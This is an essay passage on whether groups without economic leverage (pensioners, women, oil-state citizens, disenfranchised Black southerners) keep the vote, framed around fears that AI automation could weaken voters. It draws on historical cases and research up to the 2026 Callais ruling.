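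The "triple lock", a much more expensive promise, has since proved less secure. It raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%. By the end of the current parliament, this will cost £15.5 billion a year more than linking pensions to earnings alone, according to an official forecast quoted in the Resolution Foundation's *Recycling savings from ending the triple lock into social care*. On September 29, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would replace the triple lock from April 2030.

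Self (2026) reports in *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030 to fund National Care* that Burnham kept the triple lock for the rest of the parliament because Labour had promised it in its manifesto. A general election is due by August 2029, so pensioners can vote against the change before it takes effect. Under the new rule, the pension will still keep pace with earnings in the long run and will rise each year by at least inflation or 2.5%. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, calculates that if this rule had applied since 2012, the pension would now be 5.9% lower than it is, but 4.5% higher than under a simple link to earnings. The savings will help pay for a National Care Service with no charges for personal care, in what the Prime Minister's Office called a new settlement for older people. Pensioners could not stop the change, but the government seems to have thought it had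 to offer them something in return.

### How women won the vote

In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Almost 32,000 women had signed petitions for the vote that year, nearly a quarter of the adult women of European descent. The country was at peace, and the campaigners did not call a strike.

The political scientist Dawn Teele explains cases like this in *Forging the Franchise* (2018), which compares Britain, France and the United States. She argues that women won the vote when politicians in a close contest thought women would help them win, and when a broad movement had shown that women could be organized. A party that felt safe had no reason to add voters whose loyalty it could not predict. In Colorado, men approved women's suffrage in an 1893 referendum, soon after the new Populist Party had broken the Republicans' hold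 on the state.

France fits this theory better than it fits the idea that people win the vote through their work. Before the First World War, women made up more than a third of the French workforce, a larger share than in Britain or the United States. But the governing Radicals feared that Catholic women would vote for the right, and the suffrage movement was too small and divided to change their minds. The Senate rejected women's suffrage in 1922, and French women did not get the vote until 1944. The war makes the reforms around 1918 harder to interpret.

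A group without leverage may have to wait a long time for the vote, as women in Switzerland did. Two-thirds of the men who voted in a 1959 referendum rejected women's suffrage, and about two-thirds accepted it in 1971. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden still barred women from voting in cantonal affairs until Switzerland's highest court ordered it to let them vote in 1990. Courts can therefore extend the vote as well as defend it, at least where the losing side usually obeys court rulings.

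These women had more leverage than their campaigns used. They raised children, cooked and nursed the sick, mostly without pay, and elites could not have kept a workforce without them. On October 24, 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women stopped paid and unpaid work for a day, and schools, nurseries and many businesses had to close. But women could not easily use this power to win the vote, because if they had stopped feeding their children, the children would have suffered before any government came under pressure.

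Men who already had the vote also granted it to women in most of these cases. These men lived with women, and their parties competed in elections. Teele's theory explains how elections can bring in new voters who have no leverage, but it applies only where elections are already competitive, so it is of little use to people trying to regain the vote from a ruler who has no rivals.

### What women's votes changed

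Women's votes seem to have changed policy quickly. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), by the economist Grant Miller, compares changes in American states after they gave women the vote with changes over the same period in states that had not yet done so. Local public health spending rose by roughly 35% within a year of suffrage. Much of the money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families to boil milk, wash their hands and keep food clean. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, which would be about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

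Child deaths might have fallen anyway in states that were getting richer or more progressive. Miller's best answer is that deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, while a general rise in living standards should have reduced deaths from other causes too. But a strong local movement for public health could have produced both the hygiene campaigns and the votes for suffrage, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

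In 1921, a year after women had won the vote everywhere in the United States, Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for health services for mothers and infants. Politicians had feared that women would vote as a bloc and punish anyone who opposed the act. When women did not vote as a bloc, Congress let the program end in 1929. Voters without other leverage may therefore get less once politicians learn how they vote.

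*Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?* (1999), by John Lott and Lawrence Kenny, examines state budgets between 1870 and 1940. Lott and Kenny estimated that suffrage raised state spending by about 14% at first and by more later, as more women voted. Men in some states might have come to want both suffrage and bigger government, so they also checked states that had to accept women's suffrage because of the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920, and found that spending grew there too.

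That check is weaker than it looks because all those states changed in the same year, when they were also starting to build roads for cars and expand high schools. Comparing states that adopted suffrage at different times can also mislead, because early adopters, whose spending is still rising, may serve as the benchmark for later ones. Still, there is similar evidence from Western Europe. In *Female Voting Power* (2008), Toke Aidt and Bianca Dallal estimated that women's suffrage raised social spending in six countries there by 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP in the short run, and by several times as much in the long run.

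Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker, in *Municipal Housekeeping* (2015), attribute up to a third of the rise in public school spending in the American South between 1920 and 1940 to women's suffrage. White schools gained far more than black schools, because most black southerners still could not vote. This suggests that being needed as workers was a poor substitute for a vote, since black southerners did much of the region's work.

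The measures that followed women's suffrage, such as boiled milk and visiting nurses, cost the rich little. Scheve and Stasavage found that extending the vote to all men had not raised top tax rates either. Women's suffrage is good evidence that elected governments respond to people who don't threaten them with strikes or revolts, but mainly on matters where elites have little reason to resist.

### The resource curse

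Oil states are a harsher test because the government itself can do without most people's work. Rentier state theory begins with taxes. Suppose a king collects 20% of an economy worth $50 billion, or $10 billion a year. If half his subjects refuse to pay until he calls a parliament, he loses $5 billion. If he instead gets $9.5 billion from oil and only $0.5 billion from taxes, the same refusal costs him $250 million, a loss he can ignore.

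Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and region. He suggested three reasons: rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for more police and soldiers, and their people are slower to move into the skilled jobs and cities where they might organize. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he calculated that oil states were about 50% more likely than others to be autocracies.

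Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil in 1938, so comparing it with Denmark can't show how oil changed it. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They also compared oil countries with similar ones that had no oil, to estimate how the oil countries would have developed without it. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and in some tests oil seemed to help democracy.

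Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hid the effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized it. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had held back democracy since about 1980, though not before.

The reply is persuasive, partly because the theory is about money that reaches rulers. Oil money that went to a foreign company did much less to free a king from depending on his subjects. But Haber and Menaldo are right that many oil autocracies were autocracies already. The evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive is much stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. It therefore gives the most reason to worry that people who have lost their elections will struggle to get them back.

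Automation could differ from oil in a similar way, depending on who gets the money. If a government owned the machines or taxed them heavily, it would resemble an oil state after nationalization. If a few companies kept the profits, voters would face rich owners instead of a rich ruler. Writers who use the oil states as a warning about AI, such as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, usually have the first case in mind. (Their claim that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty is wrong. Gulf rulers have given citizens free health care, cheap housing and government jobs without needing much work from them.)

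Ross also argues, in *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), that oil wealth reduces women's political power because it pushes out the export factories that often give women their first jobs outside the home. Women who don't work outside the home have fewer chances to meet, organize and press for their rights. Critics say religion and family customs explain more of the pattern. But if Ross is right, work helps people use their votes even when they never strike.

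### Norway and Kuwait

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage by 1915, so when it began producing oil in 1971, its voters and parliament could decide how to use the money. The state put most of it in a fund, now worth about $2 trillion, and normally spends only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Autor and Kausik write that the fund plausibly benefits most of Norway's citizens, and they contrast Norway with mineral-rich countries where monarchs or a few oligarchs control the economy.

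Norway shows that a large income from oil need not harm an established democracy, but it is much weaker evidence about voters without leverage, because Norwegians never lost theirs. Most adults have jobs, about half of employees belong to unions, and most government revenue still comes from outside the oil industry. In July 2022 the government stopped a strike by offshore workers on its first day, because the unions' plans would soon have cut gas exports by more than half.

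Kuwait is a better test. It has about 1.5 million citizens, and most of those with jobs work for the state, while foreigners hold nearly all private-sector jobs. Oil pays for most of the budget, and citizens pay no income tax. Yet for much of its history Kuwait had an elected assembly with real power.

In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb traces Kuwait's strong parliament to a threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait as its own territory within days of Kuwait's independence in 1961. The emir did not need his citizens' labor, but he needed their loyalty and other countries' recognition, so he agreed to an elected assembly and a constitution that limited his family's power. The United Arab Emirates faced no such threat and never got a strong parliament.

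Kuwait's emir chose the prime minister, but the assembly's elected members could block laws, question ministers in public and vote to remove them. In 2008 the government dropped a $17.4 billion venture with the American company Dow Chemical after members threatened to question the prime minister about it. Kuwait later had to pay Dow about $2.2 billion in compensation. Herb argues that the assembly mostly served the interests of voters on the state payroll. It protected their salaries and benefits and resisted projects that would have enriched the ruling family and big merchants. In the Emirates, where no assembly could block them, rulers built up private business with foreign labor and profited from it. Kuwait's assembly did constrain elites, though some of what it blocked might have helped the country in the long run.

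However, Kuwait's assembly could not stop the ruling family from suspending it from 1976 to 1981 and again in 1986. The family promised to restore the assembly while in exile during the Iraqi occupation of 1990, when it again needed its citizens' support. Elections resumed in 1992.

The latest suspension followed years of deadlock between the assembly and emir-appointed governments. According to DW's *Kuwait* (2024), the country had held four elections in as many years. The emir, Mishal al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly in February 2024, but voters in April elected one much like it. On May 10 he suspended the assembly for up to four years, along with seven articles of the constitution, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*. He said he would not "allow democracy to be used to destroy the state", as translated in Verfassungsblog's *The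 Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away* (2024).

The emir and his government took over the assembly's power to make laws. He promised a review of the democratic process, but International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) notes that the decree set out no clear way to bring the assembly back. The four years end in May 2028. New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait's Parliament* suggests there is some reason to expect the assembly to recover, because it has done so twice before. But its last recovery came about only because of a foreign invasion.

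Policy changed once the assembly was gone. In March 2025 the government authorized itself by decree to borrow up to 30 billion dinars (about $97 billion), after the assembly had refused for years to pass a new debt law. It has also taken away many people's citizenship, and with it any future right to vote. By May 2025, AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost their citizenship since August 2024, at least 26,000 of them women. These changes are good evidence that the assembly had been a real constraint. The emir met little open resistance, which fits the view that votes without other backing last only as long as a ruler allows them.

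But rulers who need workers can also suspend a parliament if workers do not want to protect it. Tunisia has little oil, and its main union federation was strong enough to help settle a political crisis in 2013, for which it shared a Nobel Peace Prize. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament anyway. Many Tunisians were tired of the parties in it, and the federation did not call a general strike to defend them.

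Kuwaitis also had some leverage, because the state needed their labor. Citizens held most of the posts in the ministries and many in the army, and some ran the oil industry. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers went on strike over pay and cut production from about 3 million barrels a day to 1.1 million on the first day. They returned to work after three days without winning their demands.

Foreign workers in Kuwait are in the opposite position. Private business would stop without them, but they can't vote, and the state gives them far less than it gives citizens. An employer can replace any one of them, and the government can deport those who strike. So elites may depend on a group's work without that group having much leverage, and may look after another group that does little work.

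### Protections that full automation would remove

Pensioners and women voted in the same elections as workers, and no government could cancel an election for them alone. People who could strike may therefore have protected them, as Borretti thinks they protect office workers. Under full automation, nobody could provide this protection.

Pensioners also have a moral claim that people who had never worked could not make. Roosevelt said that paying into Social Security gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. Pensioners' working children have reason to defend the program too, since they might otherwise have to support their parents. A generation without jobs would need some other basis for its claim. If voters saw the payments as charity, recipients might have as little influence as Americans on welfare. Campbell's research suggests that a payment every adult received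 by right would probably make recipients more politically active.

People who lived on such payments would at least be a large share of voters. American pensioners won most of their fights with about a sixth of the adult population, while under full automation nearly everyone might depend on the state. No party could win an election against them. But Kuwait's voters already depended on the state in much the same way, and the emir, who had never had to win an election, was still able to suspend their assembly.

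## How elites have taken the vote away

Kuwait's emir stopped elections for everyone. Elites have more often kept elections going and stopped particular people from voting. They have sometimes done this with guns, but usually with rules about money, residence or schooling that seemed to apply to everyone.

### Taxes, residence and weighted votes

The simplest tool is to require voters to own a certain amount of property or pay a certain amount of tax, which lets whoever sets the amount decide who can vote. In France before 1848, a man had to pay 200 francs a year in direct taxes to vote, and only about 240,000 people out of roughly 35 million qualified. The revolution of February 1848 gave the vote to all men, more than nine million of them.

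Conservatives won a majority in the French assembly in 1849, but the left did well in by-elections in Paris the next spring. The assembly responded with a law of May 31, 1850 that didn't mention class or income but required voters to have lived in the same canton for three years instead of six months. They usually had to prove it from the tax rolls or with a statement from their employer. Workers often moved to find jobs, many paid no direct tax, and an employer could refuse to sign. About three million men lost the vote, nearly a third of the electorate.

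Republican leaders told their supporters not to rebel, because the army had killed thousands of Parisian workers during an uprising two years earlier. They organized a petition instead, and the assembly ignored it. President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte then asked the assembly to repeal the law, and it narrowly refused. In December 1851 he seized power with the army's help and announced that all men could vote again, but he ruled as a dictator and left voters little to decide.

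Prussia's king let nearly every man vote but made most votes count for very little. During the revolution of 1848, he had accepted an assembly elected on a broad and equal franchise. In May 1849, with the army back in control of Berlin, he decreed a new system. Officials sorted the taxpayers in each district into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes. Each class chose the same number of electors, who then chose the members of parliament.

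In 1849, Prussia divided voters into three classes that each paid a third of the tax and chose a third of the electors. Suppose 100 men in a town paid 9,000 marks in tax: a factory owner paid 3,000, nine shopkeepers paid another 3,000 between them, and ninety workers paid the rest. The factory owner would choose as many electors as the ninety workers. Across Prussia that year, the first class contained about 5% of voters and the third about 83%, so a first-class vote was worth roughly seventeen third-class votes. In Essen, the arms manufacturer Krupp was for a time the only voter in the first class. Men also had to vote aloud, where an employer or landlord could hear them.

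This system lasted until the revolution of November 1918. For decades before then, Germany's workers had been among the best organized in Europe, and its industry could not have run without them.

### Losing the vote by going on relief

Many countries barred people who lived on public assistance from voting. The English jurist William Blackstone had argued in the 1760s that property rules kept out people with "no will of their own", because whoever supported them could tell them how to vote. As American states dropped their property rules in the nineteenth century, many added rules against paupers. In *The Right to Vote* (2000), the historian Alexander Keyssar sees these laws as a way to keep requiring voters to be economically independent after they no longer had to own property.

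From 1832, a man in Britain who had taken poor relief from his parish in the previous year could not register to vote. Parliament made an exception for medical help in 1885, so a worker no longer lost his vote because the parish doctor had treated his child. It repealed the rest of the rule in 1918. Sweden kept a similar rule until 1945, and Japan's 1925 law, which gave most men the vote, excluded those on relief.

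John Stuart Mill, who wanted women to vote, supported this exclusion in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wrote that a man who could not support himself by his own labor had "no claim to the privilege of helping himself to the money of others". Mill feared that people on relief would vote to take taxpayers' money, while Blackstone feared that they would vote as their patrons told them. The two fears are hard to reconcile, but both led to the same rule, and under full automation both would apply to nearly everyone.

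In 1934, when millions of American families had recently lost their incomes in the Great Depression, fourteen state constitutions still barred people on relief from voting. Keyssar describes attempts to enforce or extend such rules, including one in Lewiston, Maine, in 1932. Most failed because too many people now needed relief for voters to see them all as idlers, and because politicians wanted recipients' support.

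Elites could easily exclude people on relief from voting only when there were few of them. Automation may therefore threaten the vote most early on, when it has put only a minority out of work and the majority still pays to support them.

### How southern Democrats removed black voters

After the American Civil War, Union troops and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870, which banned racial discrimination in voting, enabled black men in the South to vote. As late as 1876, about three-quarters of eligible black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina, according to Naidu (2012), *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*. In 1877, the federal government stopped using troops to protect the southern state governments that black voters had elected.

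The Democrats, then the party of the South's white landowners, began with violence and fraud. Armed groups attacked black voters, and election officials stuffed ballot boxes or pretended to lose ballots. Governors appointed loyal election supervisors, and some polling places were far from black communities. Legislatures then made voting harder for people who couldn't read. Some states made voters put a separate ballot for each office into the correct box, out of as many as eight, and threw out all of a man's votes if he got one wrong. Secret ballot laws stopped anyone from helping him. Tennessee's turnout fell from 78% to 50% after it passed such a law in 1889, according to the history site Bunk.

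Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025) argue that the more famous laws, poll taxes and literacy tests, had to come second. Most of them required changes to state constitutions, and Democrats could not win the votes for those changes while black men voted freely. Even after years of fraud and intimidation, South Carolina's voters approved a constitutional convention in 1894 by fewer than 2,000 votes. Using turnout in 841 southern counties, Jones and colleagues estimate that black voting fell more during the years of violence, fraud and ballot-box laws than after poll taxes and literacy tests.

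The federal government could still have intervened. It prosecuted southern election crimes into the 1890s, and a bill of 1890 would have extended its supervision of elections. Democrats in Congress blocked it and repealed much of the enforcement law in 1894. The Republicans, who had once depended on black votes in the South, put up little resistance, and from 1896 they won national elections comfortably without those votes. Many northerners also favored a smaller electorate. Between 1889 and 1913, nine states outside the South began requiring voters to read English, according to History Matters.

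Mississippi wrote its new rules into its constitution in 1890. South Carolina followed in 1895, Louisiana in 1898, North Carolina in 1900, Alabama in 1901, Virginia in 1902 and Georgia in 1908, while other southern states relied mainly on poll taxes. They used several tools together:

- A poll tax was usually one or two dollars a year, but a sharecropper might see little cash, and had to pay six to nine months before the election and keep the receipt. In some states unpaid years added up. Alabama charged $1.50 a year, so a man who had never paid could eventually owe $36.
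- A literacy test let a local registrar decide who had read or explained a passage well enough. A separate "understanding clause" let the registrar pass a white man who couldn't read.
- A grandfather clause excused men from the test if they or their ancestors could vote before 1867, when almost no black southerners could.
- A white primary kept black voters out of the Democratic Party's choice of candidates. This left them with almost nothing to decide, because the Democrat nearly always won the general election.

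Violence continued alongside the new laws. In November 1898, armed whites in Wilmington, North Carolina, killed black residents and forced the elected city government to resign. The president did not intervene, and within two years the state adopted a literacy test for voters.

### Louisiana, 1896 to 1904

Louisiana shows how the steps worked together. In the 1896 election for governor, an alliance of Populists and Republicans won more than two-fifths of the official vote, despite widespread fraud. The Democrats in the legislature passed new registration laws and called a referendum on holding a constitutional convention. Registration figures come from 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* and, for 1888, from *The Louisiana Story*.

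| | White registered voters | Black registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 126,884 | 127,923 |
| 1897 | 164,088 | 130,344 |
| January 1898 | 74,133 | 12,902 |
| 1900 | 125,437 | 5,320 |

By the time Louisiana held the referendum, about 90% of black voters and 55% of white voters had disappeared from the rolls. The remaining voters approved the convention by 36,178 to 7,578. The committee chairman Thomas Semmes said that the delegates had met "to establish the supremacy of the white race". The delegates put the constitution into effect without a popular vote because they feared that voters would reject it.

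The new constitution therefore had few black voters left to remove. It mainly let white voters back in while keeping black voters out. White men had three and a half months to register under the grandfather clause, and most of the missing white voters returned by 1900. Black registration kept falling, to 1,342 in 1904 and 598 in 1922. Seats in the legislature still depended on total population, so white landowners in parishes with black majorities gained the representation of the black residents they had disenfranchised.

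Black citizens in Louisiana sued repeatedly and lost. The rules didn't mention race, and the US Supreme Court had upheld similar ones in Mississippi in 1898. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a case from Alabama, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if white Alabamians had conspired to keep black men from voting, a court order to register black voters would achieve nothing. He told the black men to seek help from the state that had disenfranchised them or from Congress, which had stopped defending their right to vote.

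### Who gained

The historian J. Morgan Kousser argued in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974) that the South's disfranchisement laws themselves reduced voting. An older view held that violence and fraud had already done so before the laws passed. In Kousser's account, well-off Democrats from the plantation counties led the campaign for the laws and used it to take the vote from poor white opponents as well as black ones.

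Naidu tested the laws' effects by comparing neighboring counties across state borders. These counties had similar soil, crops and prejudices, but one might have a poll tax or literacy test years before the other. He found that each poll tax or literacy test cut turnout by 8% to 22%. His results don't really contradict those of Jones and colleagues, because violence that spread across a border would affect both counties, and his comparison would not detect it.

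After the laws, the number of teachers per child fell by between 10% and 23% in black schools, with no clear change in white schools. Land values rose about 3.5%, even though the black population fell by about 4%, which should have made labor scarcer. Naidu calculates that black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income, that landowners gained about 12%, and that poor whites gained little. This supports Kousser's view of who benefited.

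The evidence that turnout and black schooling fell is stronger than the evidence that land values rose. Both falls appeared whether Naidu used only counties on state borders or all southern counties. With all southern counties, the rise in land values was about half as large and could have been due to chance. His estimates of gains and losses also depend on a model of how wages, land prices and migration respond to taxes.

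### Why being needed was not enough

Southern planters took the vote away from black workers while relying heavily on their labor. North Carolina's school superintendent warned in 1910 that if the state withdrew black children's schooling, their parents would leave, causing "a complication of the labor problem". Elites knew they depended on these workers and sometimes paid to keep them from leaving. The economic historian Robert Margo, whose work Naidu draws on, found that competition for workers helped preserve some black schools after black parents had lost the vote.

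But planters had other ways to keep their workers. After the Civil War, southern states passed Black Codes that forced freed people to sign labor contracts and made unemployment a crime. Governments then leased convicts to private businesses, as the Economic Policy Institute describes. Later laws punished employers who lured workers away. Sharecroppers also often owed money to the landlord or the local store.

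Striking was also dangerous. In November 1887, about 10,000 sugar workers in Louisiana, most of them black, went on strike at harvest time, when a delay could ruin the crop. They had as much leverage as farmworkers are ever likely to have. The governor sent the militia, and the strike collapsed after armed whites killed at least 30 black people in the town of Thibodaux.

Depending on workers can give elites a reason to take away their vote, because workers with votes can tax land, fund schools and repeal the laws that tie them to an employer. The planters gained from disenfranchisement partly because they went on employing the people they had disenfranchised. This history is strong evidence against the idea that elites let workers vote as long as they need their labor.

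Defenders of the AI argument can reasonably reply that Borretti's formula requires people to be able to act together as well as withhold vital work, and that terror kept workers in the South from acting together. On that reading, though, elites' need for labor protects votes only where workers can organize without being killed. Defenders could also point out that the Southern case provides no evidence about whether people whose work nobody needs can keep the vote.

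Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all by 1970, so black southerners regained the vote just as planters were ceasing to need their labor. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999) that planters had long used their power in Congress to keep federal welfare programs from weakening their control over workers, and that this motive faded as machines replaced workers. If they are right, automation removed one reason for keeping people powerless. But most black southerners remained employable, and many moved to cities, where they had jobs, wages and stronger organizations.

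### How black southerners got the vote back

Black southerners could not use elections to regain the vote, so they needed help from outside the South. Some came from the Supreme Court, which struck down the grandfather clause in 1915 and the white primary in 1944 after years of lawsuits by civil rights lawyers. States responded by making literacy tests harder. In Alabama in 1958, the federal Civil Rights Commission heard from 33 black people who had been unable to register. Twenty-six of them had finished high school and ten had college degrees.

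Migration also helped, because several million black southerners moved to the North and West between 1910 and 1970 and could vote there. By the 1940s they could swing close elections in large states such as New York and Illinois, so presidents of both parties had a reason to care about civil rights.

Organizers in the South found ways to apply pressure without striking. For more than a year from December 1955, black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the city's segregated buses. The bus company lost much of its income because they had been most of its passengers, but the city held out until the Supreme Court ruled against it. In Birmingham in 1963, a boycott of downtown stores and mass protests, which police attacked with dogs and fire hoses, pushed business owners to negotiate. People without jobs could also boycott, as long as they had money to withhold and whoever provided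 it could not cut it off.

Lawsuits alone were too slow. In Dallas County, Alabama, the federal government spent four years in court over voter registration, and the number of black voters rose from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 black adults. On March 7, 1965, state troopers in Selma, the county's main town, beat peaceful marchers in front of television cameras. Eight days later, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law. He also sent soldiers to protect the marchers when they set out again.

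The Voting Rights Act became law that August. It banned literacy tests in the places that had used them most to exclude voters, and let the federal government send examiners to register people there. To stop officials from replacing each banned rule with a new one, it also required states and counties with a record of exclusion to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court before changing any election rule, a procedure known as preclearance. Voters no longer had to spend years proving that a change had hurt them, because officials had to show it was harmless before using it.

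Cascio and Washington's *Valuing the Vote* (2012; final version 2014) reports that black registration in the southern states with literacy tests rose from an average of 34% in 1964 to 57% in 1968. In the rest of the South it rose from 60% to 71%. The change was greatest in Mississippi, where fewer than 8% of black adults could vote just before the Voting Rights Act and more than half could by 1967, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the research.

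Cascio and Washington then compared state aid to counties with larger and smaller black populations, before and after 1965, in states that had used literacy tests and in southern states that had not. Aid shifted toward counties with more black residents, and the shift was larger where the act had ended literacy tests. In their 2012 draft, they estimated a gain of 12.4% in aid per person for the average county in those states. The estimate in a later version was 16.4%, as Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reported. Nearly three-quarters of such aid went to education.

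School desegregation and new federal spending happened in the same years, and Cascio and Washington could only control for them statistically. But black southerners still held few seats in state government, so white politicians were probably responding to black votes. Governor George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, was courting black voters by the 1970s.

### Shelby County and Callais

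Preclearance stopped almost everywhere in 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Shelby County v. Holder* that the formula Congress used to choose which places needed approval relied on outdated figures. It has not resumed because Congress has not passed a new formula. On the day of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that favors stronger voting protections, later found that the gap between white and black turnout had grown faster in the places that used to need approval than in similar places elsewhere. Other researchers found no clear fall in black turnout soon after the ruling, perhaps because the decision prompted campaigns to get people to the polls.

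Voters could still sue under Section 2 of the act, which applies nationwide. Since 1982, Congress had allowed them to win by showing that a rule had a discriminatory result, without proving intent. The Supreme Court made such suits harder to win against voting rules in 2021 and against district maps on April 29, 2026, when it decided *Louisiana v. Callais* 6–3.

About a third of Louisiana's people are black, but the state's 2022 map gave them a majority in only one of six congressional districts. After a judge found that this probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the legislature drew a second majority-black district, and other voters sued. The Supreme Court held that the second district was unconstitutional racial discrimination because Section 2 had not required it. Challengers now need evidence that strongly suggests a state intended to give minority voters less opportunity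 because of their race.

Challengers also have to separate race from party, which is difficult where most black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans. A legislature can say it split up a group of voters because they were Democrats, and federal courts let it draw districts for partisan advantage. Challengers have to offer an alternative map that meets the state's political goals. If Louisiana's goal is five Republican seats out of six, a map with a second district that elects a Democrat can't meet it.

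Justice Samuel Alito argued for the majority that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, that the South has changed greatly, and that lower courts had been forcing states to sort voters by race. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent that a state could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power" without legal consequence, as quoted in JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026).

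*Callais* made it easier for states to draw districts where some voters can still cast ballots but rarely elect the candidate they prefer. Within about a month, Louisiana's legislature approved a map without the second majority-black district, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). The Supreme Court also let Alabama use a redrawn district after a lower court had found that its lines reflected intentional discrimination and gave candidates preferred by black voters "zero chance" of winning there.

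One of those candidates, the black Democrat Shomari Figures, still kept his seat in the redrawn Alabama district in November 2026, thanks to very high black turnout in a strong year for Democrats. The number of black members of the House will still fall from 63 to 60, according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026), though retirements and campaigns for other offices explain part of the drop. Mahoney (2026) reported in *Louisiana Lost a Majority-Black District, but Black Voters Are Still Showing Up* that black voters cast more than a third of the state's early ballots. An election law expert quoted by Schoenherr (2026) in *WashU Expert* said the midterm results may have softened the ruling's immediate political impact but did not reduce its long-term consequences. States will draw new maps after the 2030 census, and Democrats can't count on another year as strong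 as 2026.

### Why some attempts failed

Maryland's Democrats tried to copy their southern neighbors in 1905, 1909 and 1911 by proposing constitutional amendments that would have kept most black men from voting, but voters rejected all three. Maryland had a strong Republican Party and no recent history of terror at the polls on the southern scale, so black men, about a fifth of the electorate, could vote against the amendments. Many immigrants also voted against them. An immigrant whose grandfather had lived in Poland could not use a grandfather clause to avoid a voting test, and a hostile registrar might fail him.

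Louisiana's Democrats avoided such an alliance by offering poor white men a way back onto the voter rolls. This is the tactic in Weingast's model, where a ruler shares the gains with one group so that it won't help the other. The offer worked even though many poor whites still lost the vote because they could not pay the poll tax.

Southern politicians talked openly about white supremacy to their supporters, but they wrote laws that did not mention race. An open ban on black voting would have violated the Fifteenth Amendment, and might have embarrassed even a Congress that had lost interest in the issue. The neutral wording gave judges who did not want a confrontation a reason to uphold the laws, and it gave local officials room to discriminate. In the Louisiana parishes that used an understanding clause, black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points while white registration barely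 changed (Keele, Cubbison and White 2021, *Suppressing Black Votes*).

Laws made disenfranchisement easier to maintain. Fraud and violence had to be repeated at every election, and each time they risked a federal prosecution or a scandal. After 1900, a registrar could achieve the same result by asking an applicant a question and rejecting the answer. The chairman of Alabama's convention said in 1901 that white Alabamians had disfranchised black men "by doubtful methods" and would now do it "by law". Violence could continue, but planters no longer depended on it to win each election.

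In the 1960s it again became harder for southern elites to keep Black people from voting. Boycotts hurt businesses, television showed voters in other states protesters being beaten, and federal officials could jail a sheriff or register voters themselves. Black southerners had organized through churches and civil rights groups for decades, but they made the fastest gains once the federal government took their side. It had more soldiers and money than Alabama, and its politicians needed votes from outside the South.

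When a national government takes away people's vote, they have no higher government to appeal to. Foreign pressure can help, but it is rarely as strong as federal pressure was in Alabama. French workers faced this problem in 1850. Only the president had both the power and the desire to restore their votes, and he was planning a coup.

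## How elites weaken elections without abolishing them

Elites can make voters less of a threat without stopping anyone from voting. They can hold elections on schedule but limit what the winners can decide, or make it harder for the opposition to win. If they do this gradually, people may never see the single obvious violation that, in Fearon's theory, would lead them to protest.

### Why winning the vote may change little

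In Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work, giving everyone the vote leads to policies that suit the majority. Their later paper, *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), explains why it may not. Elites who lose legal power have a reason to spend more on gaining actual power by lobbying, bribing officials, taking over parties or hiring gunmen. This spending can partly or fully cancel the effect of the vote.

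Suppose ten rich families can buy one unit of power for every $1 million they spend. Ordinary citizens also have power, which varies from year to year with how well they organize. Under a dictatorship, the families spend $30 million a year and get their way whenever the citizens' power is below 30. Winning the vote then adds 20 units to the citizens' power. If the families spend $20 million more a year, for a total of $50 million, they get their way exactly as often as before, and policy stays the same. In the model they choose to do this, because the last million they spend changes their odds of getting their way as much as it did under the dictatorship.

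Citizens could spend money on politics too, but each of several million citizens would gain very little from a favorable law and would rather let someone else pay, whereas each of the ten families gains a fortune.

Acemoglu and Robinson find that making the vote somewhat more powerful can leave citizens worse off, because elites then lose more under democracy and spend more to get rid of it. If the vote becomes powerful enough, elites may give up trying, which leaves democracy secure.

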